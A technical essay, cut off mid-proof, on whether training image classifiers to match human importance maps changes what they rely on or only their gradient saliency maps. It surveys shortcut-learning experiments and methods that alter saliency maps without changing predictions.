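# Does training a vision network on human importance maps change how it decides, or only its saliency maps?

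## Saliency maps, human importance maps and training that matches them

A saliency map scores how much each pixel of an image matters to a neural network's output. Engineers and vision scientists use these maps to explain image classifiers, which are networks that assign pictures to categories such as "dog" or "shovel". Some researchers also train classifiers so that their saliency maps resemble maps of what people find important in the same pictures. Given a photograph of a dog on a lawn, a network trained this way might output "dog" and have a map with its highest scores on the dog's face, where most people would also point. The training may have changed which parts of the picture the network uses, or it may have changed little besides the map. The map looks the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether the network would still output "dog" if someone covered the face with a grey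 square.

### Gradients and reliance

A classifier produces one score for each category. This score is the category's logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Only the differences between logits count here: adding 5 to every logit changes no probability.

Most of the saliency maps in this line of work come from the input gradient, the derivative of a network output with respect to each pixel. It measures the effect of a very small change in that pixel, such as how much the "dog" output would rise if the pixel became very slightly brighter. A network relies on a feature if changing that feature, while everything else stays fixed, changes its prediction. Occlusion tests check for this directly by hiding or replacing part of the image and measuring how the prediction changes. Covering the dog's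 face, for example, is a far larger change than slightly brightening a pixel.

Gradient and reliance can come apart, as a toy network shows. Let $a$ be the amount of dog face visible in a picture and $g$ the amount of grass, each between 0 and 1, and let the "dog" score be

$$S = \min(1,\, 2g) + 0.1\,a$$

In an ordinary photograph of a dog on a lawn, $a$ and $g$ both equal 1 and the score is 1.1. A slight change in the grass doesn't affect the score because the grass term has reached its ceiling, so the gradient for the grass is zero. The gradient for the face is 0.1, so the saliency map marks only the face. Yet hiding the face lowers the score only to 1.0, while hiding the grass lowers it to 0.1. Real networks are much more complicated, but they also contain functions that level off, such as the softmax, which flattens as a probability approaches 1.

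Researchers call a saliency map plausible if it looks right to people and faithful if it shows what the network relies on. The toy network's map is plausible but unfaithful. The goal is to learn the network's decision strategy, meaning how its predictions depend on the features of its input. Researchers can do this by changing the features and observing how the predictions change.

### Two games that produce human maps

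A human importance map shows which parts of an image people selected as useful for recognizing the object. The maps discussed here come from two games, Clicktionary and ClickMe, which Thomas Serre's laboratory at Brown University developed. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) describes how both games work. Two players work together on a photograph. One selects the regions that matter for recognizing the object, and those regions gradually fill a blank canvas. The other sees only the canvas and tries to categorize the image as quickly as possible. Each pixel's value in the finished map is the probability that a participant clicked it.

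Both players in Clicktionary are people, whereas in ClickMe a person selects and VGG16, an older convolutional neural network, guesses. This made ClickMe much easier to run at scale. It has maps for 196,499 images from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs for training and testing classifiers, while Clicktionary has maps for 200. Fel and colleagues consider the Clicktionary maps more reliable. Another reason to value them is that a ClickMe player who wants to win could learn to select what helps VGG16, an incentive that Clicktionary players don't have.

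The maps contain little background. For animals, people mostly chose parts of the face, and for artefacts, the functional part, such as the spade of a shovel. These are diagnostic features, which people use to tell what category an object belongs to. A click only records a player's judgement that a region is useful, but some behavioural evidence supports these judgements. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that ClickMe maps were highly consistent across individuals, and that the marked regions helped people classify objects significantly more than regions that merely stand out visually.

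### The neural harmonizer loss

Map-alignment training adds a loss that penalizes differences between a network's saliency map and a human map or mask. The neural harmonizer of Fel and colleagues is the best-known version for ordinary photographs. They wanted a method that would work on any differentiable network and would not cost accuracy. For an image $x$ with label $y$ and human map $\phi$, and a network $f$ with weights $\theta$, the loss is

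$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\| z\big(P_i(g(f,x))\big)^{+} - z\big(P_i(\phi)\big)^{+} \right\| + \mathcal{L}_{CE}(f,x,y) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

The innermost piece, $g(f,x)$, is the network's saliency map for the image, here the input gradient. Other differentiable explanation methods could take its place.

$P_i$ is level $i$ of a Gaussian pyramid, a stack of copies of the map in which each copy is blurrier and smaller than the one before. Level 1 is the full-size map. In *Aligning human and machine vision*, the supplement to the paper, Fel, Felipe and colleagues explain that they use the pyramid because people do not click with pixel precision and because a loss that required an exact match at full resolution would be hard to optimize. At the coarse levels, a gradient in roughly the right place is enough to lower the loss.

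The function $z$ standardizes a map. It subtracts the map's mean from every value and divides by the map's standard deviation. Gradients and click probabilities come on unrelated scales, and after standardization only the pattern matters. The superscript plus keeps the positive part and sets everything else to zero, so that each map retains only its above-average regions. The supplement justifies this, too, by the imprecision of the human data, which is more trustworthy about the most important areas than about the rest. The loss then takes the distance between the two processed maps at each level and adds up the levels. (The 2022 formula uses the plain distance, while Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, his doctoral thesis, squares it.)

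The other two terms are standard. Cross-entropy, $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$, penalizes the network for giving the correct label a low probability. Weight decay, the sum of squared weights, discourages large weights. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ scale the map term and the weight decay. According to the documentation of the released code, Serre Lab's *Training* page, they default to 1.0 and 0.00001, and a flag marks which images have a human map. Images without one add nothing to the map term.

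### Details that the formula leaves open

Fel and colleagues define the saliency map as the gradient of $f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the classifier's whole vector of outputs. Each output has its own gradient, so the definition, read literally, gives one map per category. But the loss needs a single map, which means the implementation must either pick one category, most obviously the correct one, or combine several. Neither the paper nor its supplement specifies which, or whether the outputs are logits or probabilities.

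The documentation does not show whether the gradient is taken of a probability, because it lists the loss function's arguments but replaces the body with an ellipsis. The default cross-entropy object comes from the Keras library and takes probabilities as input unless the user specifies otherwise. A network that fits the defaults would therefore end in a softmax, and its output gradient would be that of a probability. This is weak evidence about how the group trained its networks in 2022.

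Whether a saliency map uses gradients of logits or of probabilities affects whether the map can change by itself. Suppose training adds the same amount to every logit, and this amount varies from image to image. The probabilities stay the same, but the gradient of every logit changes. A loss on logit gradients could therefore improve the map without changing any prediction. A loss on probability gradients cannot be reduced in this way, because two networks that assign the same probabilities throughout a neighbourhood of an image also have the same probability gradients there.

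The sign of the gradient is a separate problem. A negative gradient means that brightening the pixel lowers the output, and a pixel with a strongly negative gradient affects the output as much as one with a strongly positive gradient. Many saliency methods take absolute values for this reason. The harmonizer formula does not, and the diagram in the supplement by Fel and colleagues shows only the pyramid, the standardization and the removal of negative values, on both the human and network sides.

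For example, a map of four pixels might have gradients of 4, 1, 0 and −5. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation about 3.2, so after standardization and removal of negative values, the map's values are roughly 1.2, 0.3, 0 and 0. The last pixel has the largest effect but counts as unimportant. Taking absolute values first would give about 0.7, 0, 0 and 1.2, making the last pixel the brightest. If the implementation follows the printed formula, a network can keep strong negative gradients on the lawn, and the loss penalizes them only indirectly, through the mean and the standard deviation. Blurring adds to the problem, because positive and negative gradients in neighbouring pixels partly cancel at the coarser levels of the pyramid.

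Each training image has three colour channels and each human map has one, so the code must merge three gradients per pixel into one value, but the formula does not show how.

### Map agreement as of 2022

Before training any networks, Fel and colleagues measured how well 84 existing networks with publicly available weights agreed with people. They computed each network's gradient maps for ImageNet validation images and compared each map with the average ClickMe map for the same image. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the pixels in each map by importance and measures how similar the two rankings are.

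People do not agree perfectly with one another, so Fel and colleagues first measured how well they do agree. They split the participants at random into two halves, correlated the maps of the two halves, and repeated this 1,000 times, which gave an average correlation of 0.66. They then divided each network's correlation by 0.66, so a score of 100% means that the network agrees with people as well as one half of the participants agrees with the other.

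DenseNet121 agreed best with the human maps of the 84 networks, at 38%, which corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.25. More accurate networks agreed less. ConvNext had the highest ImageNet accuracy, 85.8%, but its agreement was 22%, the same as that of BagNet33, whose accuracy was 63%. The pattern persisted when the researchers shrank the maps by a factor of 4 or 16, so it does not come from fine-grained noise in the gradients.

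They then trained four networks with the harmonizer: VGG16, ResNet50, EfficientNetB0 and a vision transformer (ViT), which divides the image into patches and uses learned attention weights to pass information between them. They trained the networks on the whole ImageNet training set for 90 epochs (passes through the data), using mixup, which blends pairs of training images. They evaluated the networks on ClickMe maps of validation images, so the networks could not have memorized the right maps.

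The ViT changed the most. Its agreement with human importance maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6% (a raw correlation of about 0.19 to about 0.48), and its ImageNet accuracy was about 4% better. VGG16 and ResNet50 showed similar improvements. EfficientNetB0's agreement also rose a lot, but its accuracy barely improved.

The map result is large and there is little reason to doubt it. The accuracy result is less certain, because the unharmonized networks in the comparison used weights that their original developers had trained with their own recipes. Fel and colleagues checked that their recipe without the harmonizer reproduced the published accuracy of ResNet50 and VGG16, but they report no such check for the ViT, so some of its 4% gain could come from the recipe.

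On Clicktionary, accuracy and agreement traded off in the same way across the unharmonized networks, and harmonized networks again scored higher than their counterparts. Fel and colleagues show this in a plot but give no numbers in the text. The plot includes harmonized versions of VGG16, ResNet50, EfficientNetB0 and MobileNetV1, but not of the ViT, which had a large gain on ClickMe. The harmonized networks had trained on ClickMe maps, so the improvement carried over to different images and to maps that people had made for a human partner.

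The closer match to human maps did not carry over to a different kind of network map. The training loss optimized input-gradient maps. In the supplement, Fel and colleagues also applied attention rollout, which the loss did not optimize. It combines a transformer's attention weights across layers to estimate how much each patch feeds into the final layer. The correlation of these maps with ClickMe was 0.38 for the harmonized ViT and 0.393 for the ordinary one. Fel and colleagues call the result surprising and conclude that the harmonizer changes how the ViT integrates visual information into its decisions, but not how it allocates attention. That is possible, since attention rollout ignores much of what a transformer computes and could easily miss a real change. But we would expect the same numbers if the training had mainly reshaped the gradients.

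### Map agreement in later work

The Brown group has since used the same loss on other networks. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) applies it to six, including ConvNext, and uses them to predict how neurons respond to images. *Adversarial alignment* (2023) uses the loss to study adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to make a network err. Both papers describe processing the maps as in 2022, by standardizing them and then removing negative values.

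Networks without such training still show a trade-off between accuracy and agreement with human maps. Linsley and colleagues compared ClickMe maps with smoothed gradient maps from a large library of recent networks. The best match came from an adversarially trained ResNet50, meaning one trained on images altered to make it misclassify them. Its maps explained about 50% of the variance in the human maps. Agreement dropped steeply among more accurate networks. The 50% is not directly comparable with the 38% from 2022 because the measures differ.

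That winner was trained without any human maps. Fel reports that 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change faster than their input, also agree with human maps better than ordinary networks do, again without any human maps in training. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a mixture of two objectives, predicting an image's label and modelling how likely the image itself is. They varied the mixture while keeping architecture and data fixed, and agreement with ClickMe peaked at an intermediate mixture. So a network's gradients can come to look more human without the network being trained to imitate people.

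*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), however, suggests that human maps contribute something specific in training. It describes a vision transformer fine-tuned on human fixation maps, which record where people look rather than what they select. The tuned network agreed with human fixations better than the original did on all five measures. It also agreed better than a control network trained on the same number of fixation maps, shuffled among the images. A generic effect of extra training would have helped the control too. The improvement was largest on images where people's fixations were least consistent, perhaps because the original network was already close to the human maps where people agree.

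Researchers often treat agreement between a network's saliency maps and human importance maps as evidence about the network's strategy. Chang Ortega and colleagues write that the ClickMe benchmark "measures which visual evidence" a network uses, and Linsley and colleagues write that harmonizing networks aligned their visual strategies with those of humans. Both statements assume that gradient maps faithfully show what a network uses to decide, but this is disputed for networks whose gradients were the target of training.

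### Three views of the same correlation

One view is that the training changes the decision strategy. The harmonized network comes to rely on the features that people rely on, and its saliency map reflects this. A more sceptical view is that the training changes mainly the map. The gradients move onto a dog's face, for example, but the predictions still depend on much the same features as before. On the regularization view, the network may improve because the added loss constrains its gradients, as other penalties would, and the human content of the maps contributes little to the improvement.

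All three views predict that the correlation will rise, because the loss rewards agreement between the gradient map and the human map. Testing on new images shows that the network has learned a general rule for producing human-looking gradients, but not what its predictions depend on. As the toy network illustrates, a gradient describes the effect of very small changes to the picture, and covering a face is a large change. Standardization and ranking also discard the size of the gradients, so a network that barely responds to the face can score as high as one that needs it. Even the pattern can be easy to match. The average ClickMe map, which is the same for every picture, agreed with individual ClickMe maps at least as well as about half of the 84 networks did.

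Fel and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They write that two observers may consider the same regions important and still use them differently in reaching a decision, so they also ran an experiment that reveals parts of images to people and to networks. Telling a changed strategy from a changed map requires altering the face and the lawn and checking how the output responds. Testing the regularization view requires a different comparison, with networks that receive the same kind of penalty but maps that carry no information about people.

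## The view that training on human maps changes what the network uses

The case for a changed decision strategy is mostly about shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but that the designers of the task didn't intend to test, such as the lawn in photographs of dogs. The argument has four premises:

1. The same weights produce the prediction and the saliency map.
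2. Training minimizes the classification loss and the map loss together.
3. When the features that people marked do predict the label, a network that uses them does well on both losses.
4. After map-alignment training, networks behave differently on images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

A gradient map depends on the same weights as the classification because it is the slope of the classifier's own output with respect to the pixels. It can therefore change only if the function from pixels to outputs changes too. By contrast, a separate output trained to draw heat maps could learn to highlight dog faces while the classifier went on using grass.

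Training on maps and predictions together keeps the network from gaining a good map while losing accuracy. Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, fine-tuned vision transformers so that their maps matched the outlines of objects. Without a loss term to preserve the predictions, the maps came to match the outlines but accuracy collapsed. This supports the claim that map and prediction are linked, since training on the map alone also changed the predictions, but it also means that a network with a good map can still classify badly.

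The premise about marked features implies that a network can satisfy both losses by using those features. A network that recognizes dogs by their faces gets the label right and has high gradients on the face, so the two losses don't conflict. A network that still relied on the lawn would have to respond very little to small changes in the lawn in every training photograph, yet give a very different output when the lawn is removed. The toy network above has this property. Defenders of this view can accept that such networks exist and still doubt that training on thousands of varied photographs would produce one when using the face is more direct. But nothing so far rules it out, so the argument depends heavily on what happens when the shortcut stops working.

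### Penalizing gradients on a known shortcut

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, ran the experiments that most later work builds on. A network is right for the right reasons, in their sense, if its predictions are correct and the rules behind them generalize well and agree with expert knowledge. In their method, an expert marks the pixels that should not matter, and training penalizes the network's gradients there. For training image $n$, the mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 if pixel $d$ should not matter and 0 otherwise. The loss is

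$$L = -\sum_n \sum_k y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} + \lambda_1 \sum_n \sum_d \left( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk} \right)^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

where $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $k$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term is cross-entropy and the last is weight decay. The middle term grows when a slight change to a masked pixel would change the summed log probabilities. Because it uses log probabilities, adding the same amount to every logit can't lower it.

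The penalty shrinks gradients inside the mask but does not push gradients outside it to be large. Ross and colleagues chose this because even an important pixel should have a small gradient when the image is far from the network's decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be. They also had to choose $\lambda_1$ without using validation accuracy, since validation images may contain the same shortcut as the training images. They recommend a value that makes the cross-entropy and the gradient penalty about equally large, and mostly used 1,000.

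Ross and colleagues' toy colour dataset contains 5 by 5 pixel images in four colours. In one class, the four corner pixels share a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ. In the other class, neither is true. A network can classify perfectly with either rule, and a small network with two hidden layers learned the corner rule every time. When Ross and colleagues penalized gradients in the corners, it switched to the top-row rule. This took about 1,000 images with masks marking the corners, or only 50 when every training batch included some of them.

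The evidence for the switch was the location of the largest gradients, but the penalty acts on those same gradients, so a sceptic can discount this result. The same dataset offers a little behavioural evidence, because accuracy fell to chance when the penalty covered both regions. If training could easily hide a rule from the gradients while the network went on using it, accuracy should have stayed high. However, Ross and colleagues warn that this result may be misleading, because they had to make the penalty very large, and a large enough penalty outweighs the classification loss.

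Decoy MNIST gives much better evidence. MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digit images, and the decoy version adds a 4-by-4-pixel grey square to a random corner of each one. In the training images, the shade of the square is $255 - 25y$, where $y$ is the digit, so every 0 comes with a white square and every 9 with a dark one. In the test images, the shade is random. Without a penalty on gradients inside the squares, the network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but 55% on the test images. With the penalty, accuracy on the decoy test set rose to the 96% that the same architecture reaches on the ordinary MNIST test set.

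### Why a scrambled shortcut is a causal test

Ross and colleagues drew the shades of the squares at random across the whole test set, so the shade no longer carried any information about the digit. This tests whether a network relies on the shade, because nothing else in the images changed. A network that ignored the squares would do as well as on ordinary MNIST, and one that used only the squares would be right about one time in ten. The unpenalized network scored 55%, which is between the two, so it used both the digit and the square.

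Measuring accuracy doesn't involve gradients. If the penalty had only flattened the gradients on the squares, the network would have kept making the same mistakes and accuracy would have stayed near 55%. The recovery is therefore strong evidence that the network changed how it uses the squares. It doesn't show that the network recognizes digits the way people do, because a network could score 96% using strokes that no person would use.

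Ross and colleagues also ran a removal test on a table that joined flower measurements to tumour measurements. Removing the flower columns from the test data lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 81%. A network trained with a penalty on those columns was almost exactly as accurate without them as with them.

Other groups have reproduced the effect. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, found that the gradient penalty raised test accuracy on Decoy MNIST from 60.1% to 99.0%, averaged over thirty runs. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, added the same kind of squares to pictures of clothing, and the penalty raised test accuracy from 48% to 85%. They also reached 85% with no map in the loss, by adding copies of the training images with the squares randomized. The penalty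 therefore worked about as well as breaking the shortcut in the training data, which clearly affects what the network can usefully learn.

### Plant disease and skin lesions

The squares are artificial, but Schramowski and colleagues also studied a shortcut that arose by accident. They took colour photographs and hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths, of discs cut from healthy and fungus-infected sugar beet leaves. The discs lay on a nutrient gel called agar. A convolutional network distinguished infected from healthy leaves in the hyperspectral images with 99% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes, so that guessing gives 50%). Its maps showed that it recognized infected samples by the agar. The agar did reflect light differently under infected leaves, but this difference had nothing to do with symptoms on the leaf.

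A plant biologist judged that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction, and the team masked everything except the leaf. They applied the penalty at the last convolutional layer instead of the input. Grad-CAM, a saliency method, also uses the gradients at this layer, weighting the network's internal feature maps by them to produce a coarse map. Balanced accuracy fell slightly, to 95%, and the saliency maps moved onto the leaf, often onto the disease spots.

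They had no test images free of the shortcut, so they replaced the background in the existing ones. With the average background value for each wavelength in its place, the original network scored 81% and the retrained one 87%. With the average of the whole image, the scores were 50% and 82%. The retrained network did better both times, so the penalty reduced its reliance on the agar. By how much is hard to say, because one replacement gives an advantage of 6 points and the other 32. Nor did the reliance clearly disappear, since the retrained network also lost 8 or 13 points when the background changed. (Some of that loss may come from how unnatural the edited images look.)

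No setting that Schramowski and colleagues tried moved the maps of their network for ordinary colour photographs fully off the background. They explain that their hyperspectral network mainly used wavelengths outside the visible range, which colour photographs lack. This failure slightly supports the view that training on human maps changes what a network uses. If a network could easily change its map without changing its strategy, the colour network could have done so and satisfied the loss. Its map seems to have stayed on the agar because the leaf offered too little information to replace what the agar provided. However, this is only one failed optimization, and a longer search over settings might have ended differently.

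Rieger and colleagues used a loss that pushes the contribution of unwanted pixels towards zero, rather than penalizing a gradient. They measured this contribution with contextual decomposition, which splits each logit, layer by layer, into the part due to a chosen group of pixels and the part due to everything else. They tested the method on a large public collection of skin images, in which about half of the benign lesions appear next to a colourful patch and none of the malignant ones do. A network can therefore identify many benign lesions from the patch alone.

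Rieger and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one. On test images without patches, the new penalty raised AUC from 0.87 to 0.89. A network trained only on images without patches reached 0.88. Ross's gradient penalty lowered AUC to 0.75, although memory limits kept them from trying many settings for it. After training with the new penalty, the patches also had less weight in Grad-CAM maps, which the loss did not optimize.

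The gain is small, and the test is less direct than the one with random squares. Leaving out the images with patches shows how well the network classifies lesions from the skin alone, but not how a patch would affect its prediction. Testing that would require adding a patch to an image of a malignant lesion and checking whether the prediction changed to benign.

### Guidance towards whole objects

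Chefer and colleagues fine-tuned seven existing vision transformers, all trained on ImageNet, without targeting a particular shortcut. They fine-tuned each on 1,500 images that came with masks of the foreground object, and computed relevance maps by combining attention weights with gradients. One loss term pushes relevance in the background towards 0, a weaker one pushes relevance on the object towards 1, and a third raises the network's confidence in the class it already predicts.

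Accuracy fell by an average of 0.8 points on ImageNet. It rose by 5.8 points on ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that ordinary classifiers tend to get wrong, and by 5.0 on ObjectNet, whose photographs show objects against varied backgrounds and from unusual angles. The gains were smaller, 2.7 and 0.9 points, on two datasets of drawings and other renditions of objects, which often have little background. Automatically generated masks worked as well as human ones.

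We'd expect this pattern if the networks had come to rely less on backgrounds. But ObjectNet differs from ImageNet in angle and rotation as well as background, and nobody tested the networks on the same object with only the background changed. The result is good evidence that behaviour changed, but weaker evidence about which feature the networks stopped using.

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Using Explanations to Guide Models*, used Waterbirds-100, a dataset of pictures of birds on land or water. In training, every landbird appears on land and every waterbird on water, while the test set separates bird from background by including all four combinations. They used bounding boxes (rectangles around the bird) for only 1% of the training images. Their best-performing loss rewards the network when a high share of the map's positive values falls inside the box.

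They also reversed the task, training the network to name the background instead of the bird, with a loss that rewarded map values outside the box. Because bird and background always agree in training, the two tasks use the same images and the same labels under different names, and differ only in where the loss directs the map. The reported accuracies therefore show how often the answer followed the bird under each kind of guidance. For the reversed task, this is 100 minus the reported accuracy.

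| Network and layer of the guided map | Test images | No guidance | Guided to the bird | Guided to the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, input | Waterbirds on land | 43.4% | 56.1% | 37.2% |
| B-cos, input | Landbirds on water | 37.2% | 40.4% | 29.8% |
| ResNet50, last layer | Waterbirds on land | 53.7% | 60.7% | 43.5% |
| ResNet50, last layer | Landbirds on water | 39.6% | 56.1% | 40.6% |
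| ResNet50, input | Waterbirds on land | 53.7% | 47.9% | 47.6% |
| ResNet50, input | Landbirds on water | 39.6% | 42.4% | 49.3% |

B-cos is a variant of ResNet50 whose output breaks down into contributions from individual pixels. Guiding B-cos toward the bird made its answers follow the bird more often, and guiding it toward the background made them follow the bird less often. The ordinary ResNet50 showed much the same pattern when the loss acted on maps from its last layer. Since the images and labels were the same, the direction of the guidance must have caused the difference. This is the best evidence in these studies that the content of a map can influence how a network decides.

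The effect is far from complete, since the B-cos network's answers still depended heavily on the background after guidance. Rao and colleagues emphasize waterbirds on land, which they call the worst group, but their supplement shows that the network did worse on landbirds on water. After guidance, it classified 99% of landbirds on land correctly but still mistook about 60% of landbirds on water for waterbirds.

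The ordinary ResNet50 guided at the input is the closest match to the neural harmonizer, which also acts on pixel-level gradients of ordinary networks, though Rao and colleagues multiplied the gradients by the pixel values. The direction of the guidance had no consistent effect on this network. On landbirds on water, its answers even followed the bird more often after guidance to the background, though the results varied a lot between runs. The training may have failed to change the map. In Rao and colleagues' experiments on ordinary photographs, input-level maps of this network were noisy, and their overlap with the boxes barely improved. The harmonizer did change its maps a great deal, so this null result may not apply to it.

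### From a known shortcut to a human importance map

The clearest results come from experiments in which the researchers knew the shortcut. Ross and colleagues added the decoy squares to the images themselves, so they could mask exactly those pixels and build a test set in which the squares no longer predicted the label. A ClickMe map doesn't identify a shortcut, and a player who didn't click on the lawn hasn't judged it irrelevant. ImageNet also comes without a list of its shortcuts, and its validation images contain the same ones as its training images. Higher ImageNet accuracy after harmonization therefore can't show that a network has stopped using a shortcut, as accuracy on the decoy test set could.

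The losses also differ. Ross's penalty pushes the gradients on the shortcut towards zero, whereas the harmonizer compares standardized maps, so a network can match the human map better by raising the gradients on the face without lowering those on the lawn.

Defenders can reply that a map of useful regions also implicitly marks the rest of the image as less useful. Human importance maps contain little background, so matching them lowers the relative weight of features such as lawn, sky or a watermark in the corner, including shortcuts nobody has noticed, which a mask for one known shortcut would miss.

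Several of the experiments support this reply. On the toy colour dataset, Ross and colleagues used a mask to penalize every pixel except the corners, which in effect marked the useful region. The network then reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 training images, while an unpenalized network needed almost 10,000. Chefer and colleagues used foreground masks, and Rao and colleagues used boxes. These likewise mark an object without identifying which part of its surroundings is misleading, and both changed the networks' behaviour on new kinds of images.

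However, importance maps are narrower than object masks. Players mostly clicked on an animal's face, so a loss on their maps also discourages the network from using legs and tails, which are good evidence for "dog". The experiments with object masks don't show how that affects a network.

The reply also works only for shortcuts outside the marked region. Rieger and colleagues tested a shortcut inside it with ColorMNIST, in which each digit class has its own colour during training and the colours are inverted at test time. An ordinary network got 0.2% of the test images right, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because it had learned to match each colour to what was now the wrong digit. Ross's gradient penalty left accuracy at 0.2%. Rieger and colleagues raised it to 31.0% by penalizing the contributions of single pixels, which carry colour but no shape.

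That correction required knowing that colour was the problem, which no map of locations could have shown, because a digit's colour and shape occupy the same pixels. Similarly, a ClickMe map of a photograph has high values on a dog's face whether the players recognized the dog by the arrangement of its eyes and nose or by its fur, and a network could match the map closely by using only the texture of the fur.

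## The view that training can change the map alone

An alignment loss measures a network's map and its answers on the training images. Several groups have drastically changed networks' maps while keeping their answers almost the same. If alignment training can have this effect, a network could match ClickMe maps closely and still rely on the lawn to classify dogs. But none of these groups used human importance maps, and most set out to produce misleading maps, so applying their results to the neural harmonizer requires a further argument.

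### A shift shared by every logit

Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, even if the amount varies from image to image. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, worked out what this means for saliency maps. Take a network with logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$ and any differentiable function $g(x)$ of the image, and build a second network with

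$$\tilde f_i(x) = f_i(x) + g(x) \quad \text{for every class } i$$

In the softmax, the factor $e^{g(x)}$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The two networks assign the same probabilities to every possible image, including images with parts hidden. Their logit gradients differ:

$$\nabla_x \tilde f_i(x) = \nabla_x f_i(x) + \nabla_x g(x)$$

Since $g$ can be almost anything, so can the change in the map.

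Suppose a picture has one object pixel, $o$, and one background pixel, $b$. A two-class network with logits $2b$ and $-2b$ decides entirely by the background. Adding $10o - 2b$ to both logits leaves the difference between them at $4b$, so the network's decisions don't change. But the gradient of each logit is now larger for the object pixel than for the background pixel, so a gradient saliency map highlights the object.

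| | Original network | Shifted network |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 logit | $2b$ | $10o$ |
| Class 2 logit | $-2b$ | $10o - 4b$ |
| Gradient of the class 1 logit (object, background) | (0, 2) | (10, 0) |
| Class 1 logit minus class 2 logit | $4b$ | $4b$ |
| Gradient of that difference (object, background) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |

The class 1 map used to mark only the background and now marks only the object. Yet in both networks the probability of class 1 is $1/(1+e^{-4b})$, which is about 0.98 when $b = 1$ and 0.02 when $b = -1$. This probability does not depend on $o$, so hiding the object changes no prediction.

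The harmonizer's map processing would not reveal this. The shifted network's gradients are (10, 0) for class 1 and (10, −4) for class 2. Standardizing either gives (1, −1), and setting the negative value to zero then gives (1, 0). A human map that marks only the object also becomes (1, 0). If the loss used logit gradients, this network's maps would match the human map perfectly for both classes even though the network ignores the object.

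The gradient of the logit difference exposes the trick because $g$ cancels in any difference. With 1,000 categories there are many differences to choose from, but the cross-entropy loss combines them. For an image of class $i$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_x \ell_i = -\nabla_x f_i + \sum_j p_j \nabla_x f_j$$

Adding $g$ to every logit changes the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss by $-\nabla_x g + \sum_j p_j \nabla_x g$, which is zero because the probabilities sum to one. Anyone with a harmonized network could therefore use this gradient to recompute the network's agreement with ClickMe. If the agreement survived, a shared shift could not explain it.

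This gradient also has weaknesses. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that it is close to zero when the network is confident, so noise can easily dominate it. They also show that it can change a lot when the loss changes very little. Adding $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ to the loss changes it by at most $\epsilon$, but changes its slope by up to $m\epsilon$ for each pixel. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the slope can change by 10 while the loss changes by at most 0.001.

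The shift can also make an occlusion test misleading if the experimenter records logits. With $o = 1$, hiding the object in the shifted network lowers the class 1 logit from 10 to 0, as if the network depended on the object. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend recording the change in probability or accuracy.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, changed a VGG19 trained on ImageNet so that every logit shifted by the same amount. They summed the activations at the top left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to each logit. The probabilities stayed exactly the same, but Grad-CAM maps of the logits now highlighted the top left corner, whether the class was a football, a maze or a dog. Maps of the probabilities did not change.

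They did this without training. They also showed that ordinary training would never undo it, because a shift that doesn't change the probabilities doesn't change the cross-entropy, so no error passes back through the added connection. They suggest that a similar problem could arise by accident, because the original and altered networks have the same classification loss.

### Directions in which no photographs lie

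The shared shift works only on gradients of logits. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, found a more general way to change the map alone. They assume that real images lie on a data manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible pixel arrays. Most pixel arrays look like static, and most small changes to a photograph add a little static to it. From training and testing a network on photographs, we learn how it responds to changes along the surface, but almost nothing about how it responds to changes that leave the surface.

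Let $D$ be the number of pixel values in an image and $d$ the dimension of the manifold, with $d$ much smaller than $D$. Take any classifier output $f$ whose slopes are bounded, and any target map $h$. Anders and colleagues prove that there is another function $\tilde f$ such that, for every image $x$ on the manifold,

$$\tilde f(x) = f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(\frac{\partial \tilde f}{\partial x_i}(x) - h_i(x)\right)^2 \le \frac{d}{D}$$

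The two functions agree on every real image, so they have the same training, validation and test error. But the second function's gradient map is close to the target.

For the proof, choose coordinates near a point of the manifold so that $u_1, \dots, u_d$ run along the surface and $v_{d+1}, \dots, v_D$ lead off it. On the surface, every $v_k$ is zero. Now define

$$F(u, v) = f(u) + \sum_{k=d+1}^{D} h_k(u)\, v_k$$

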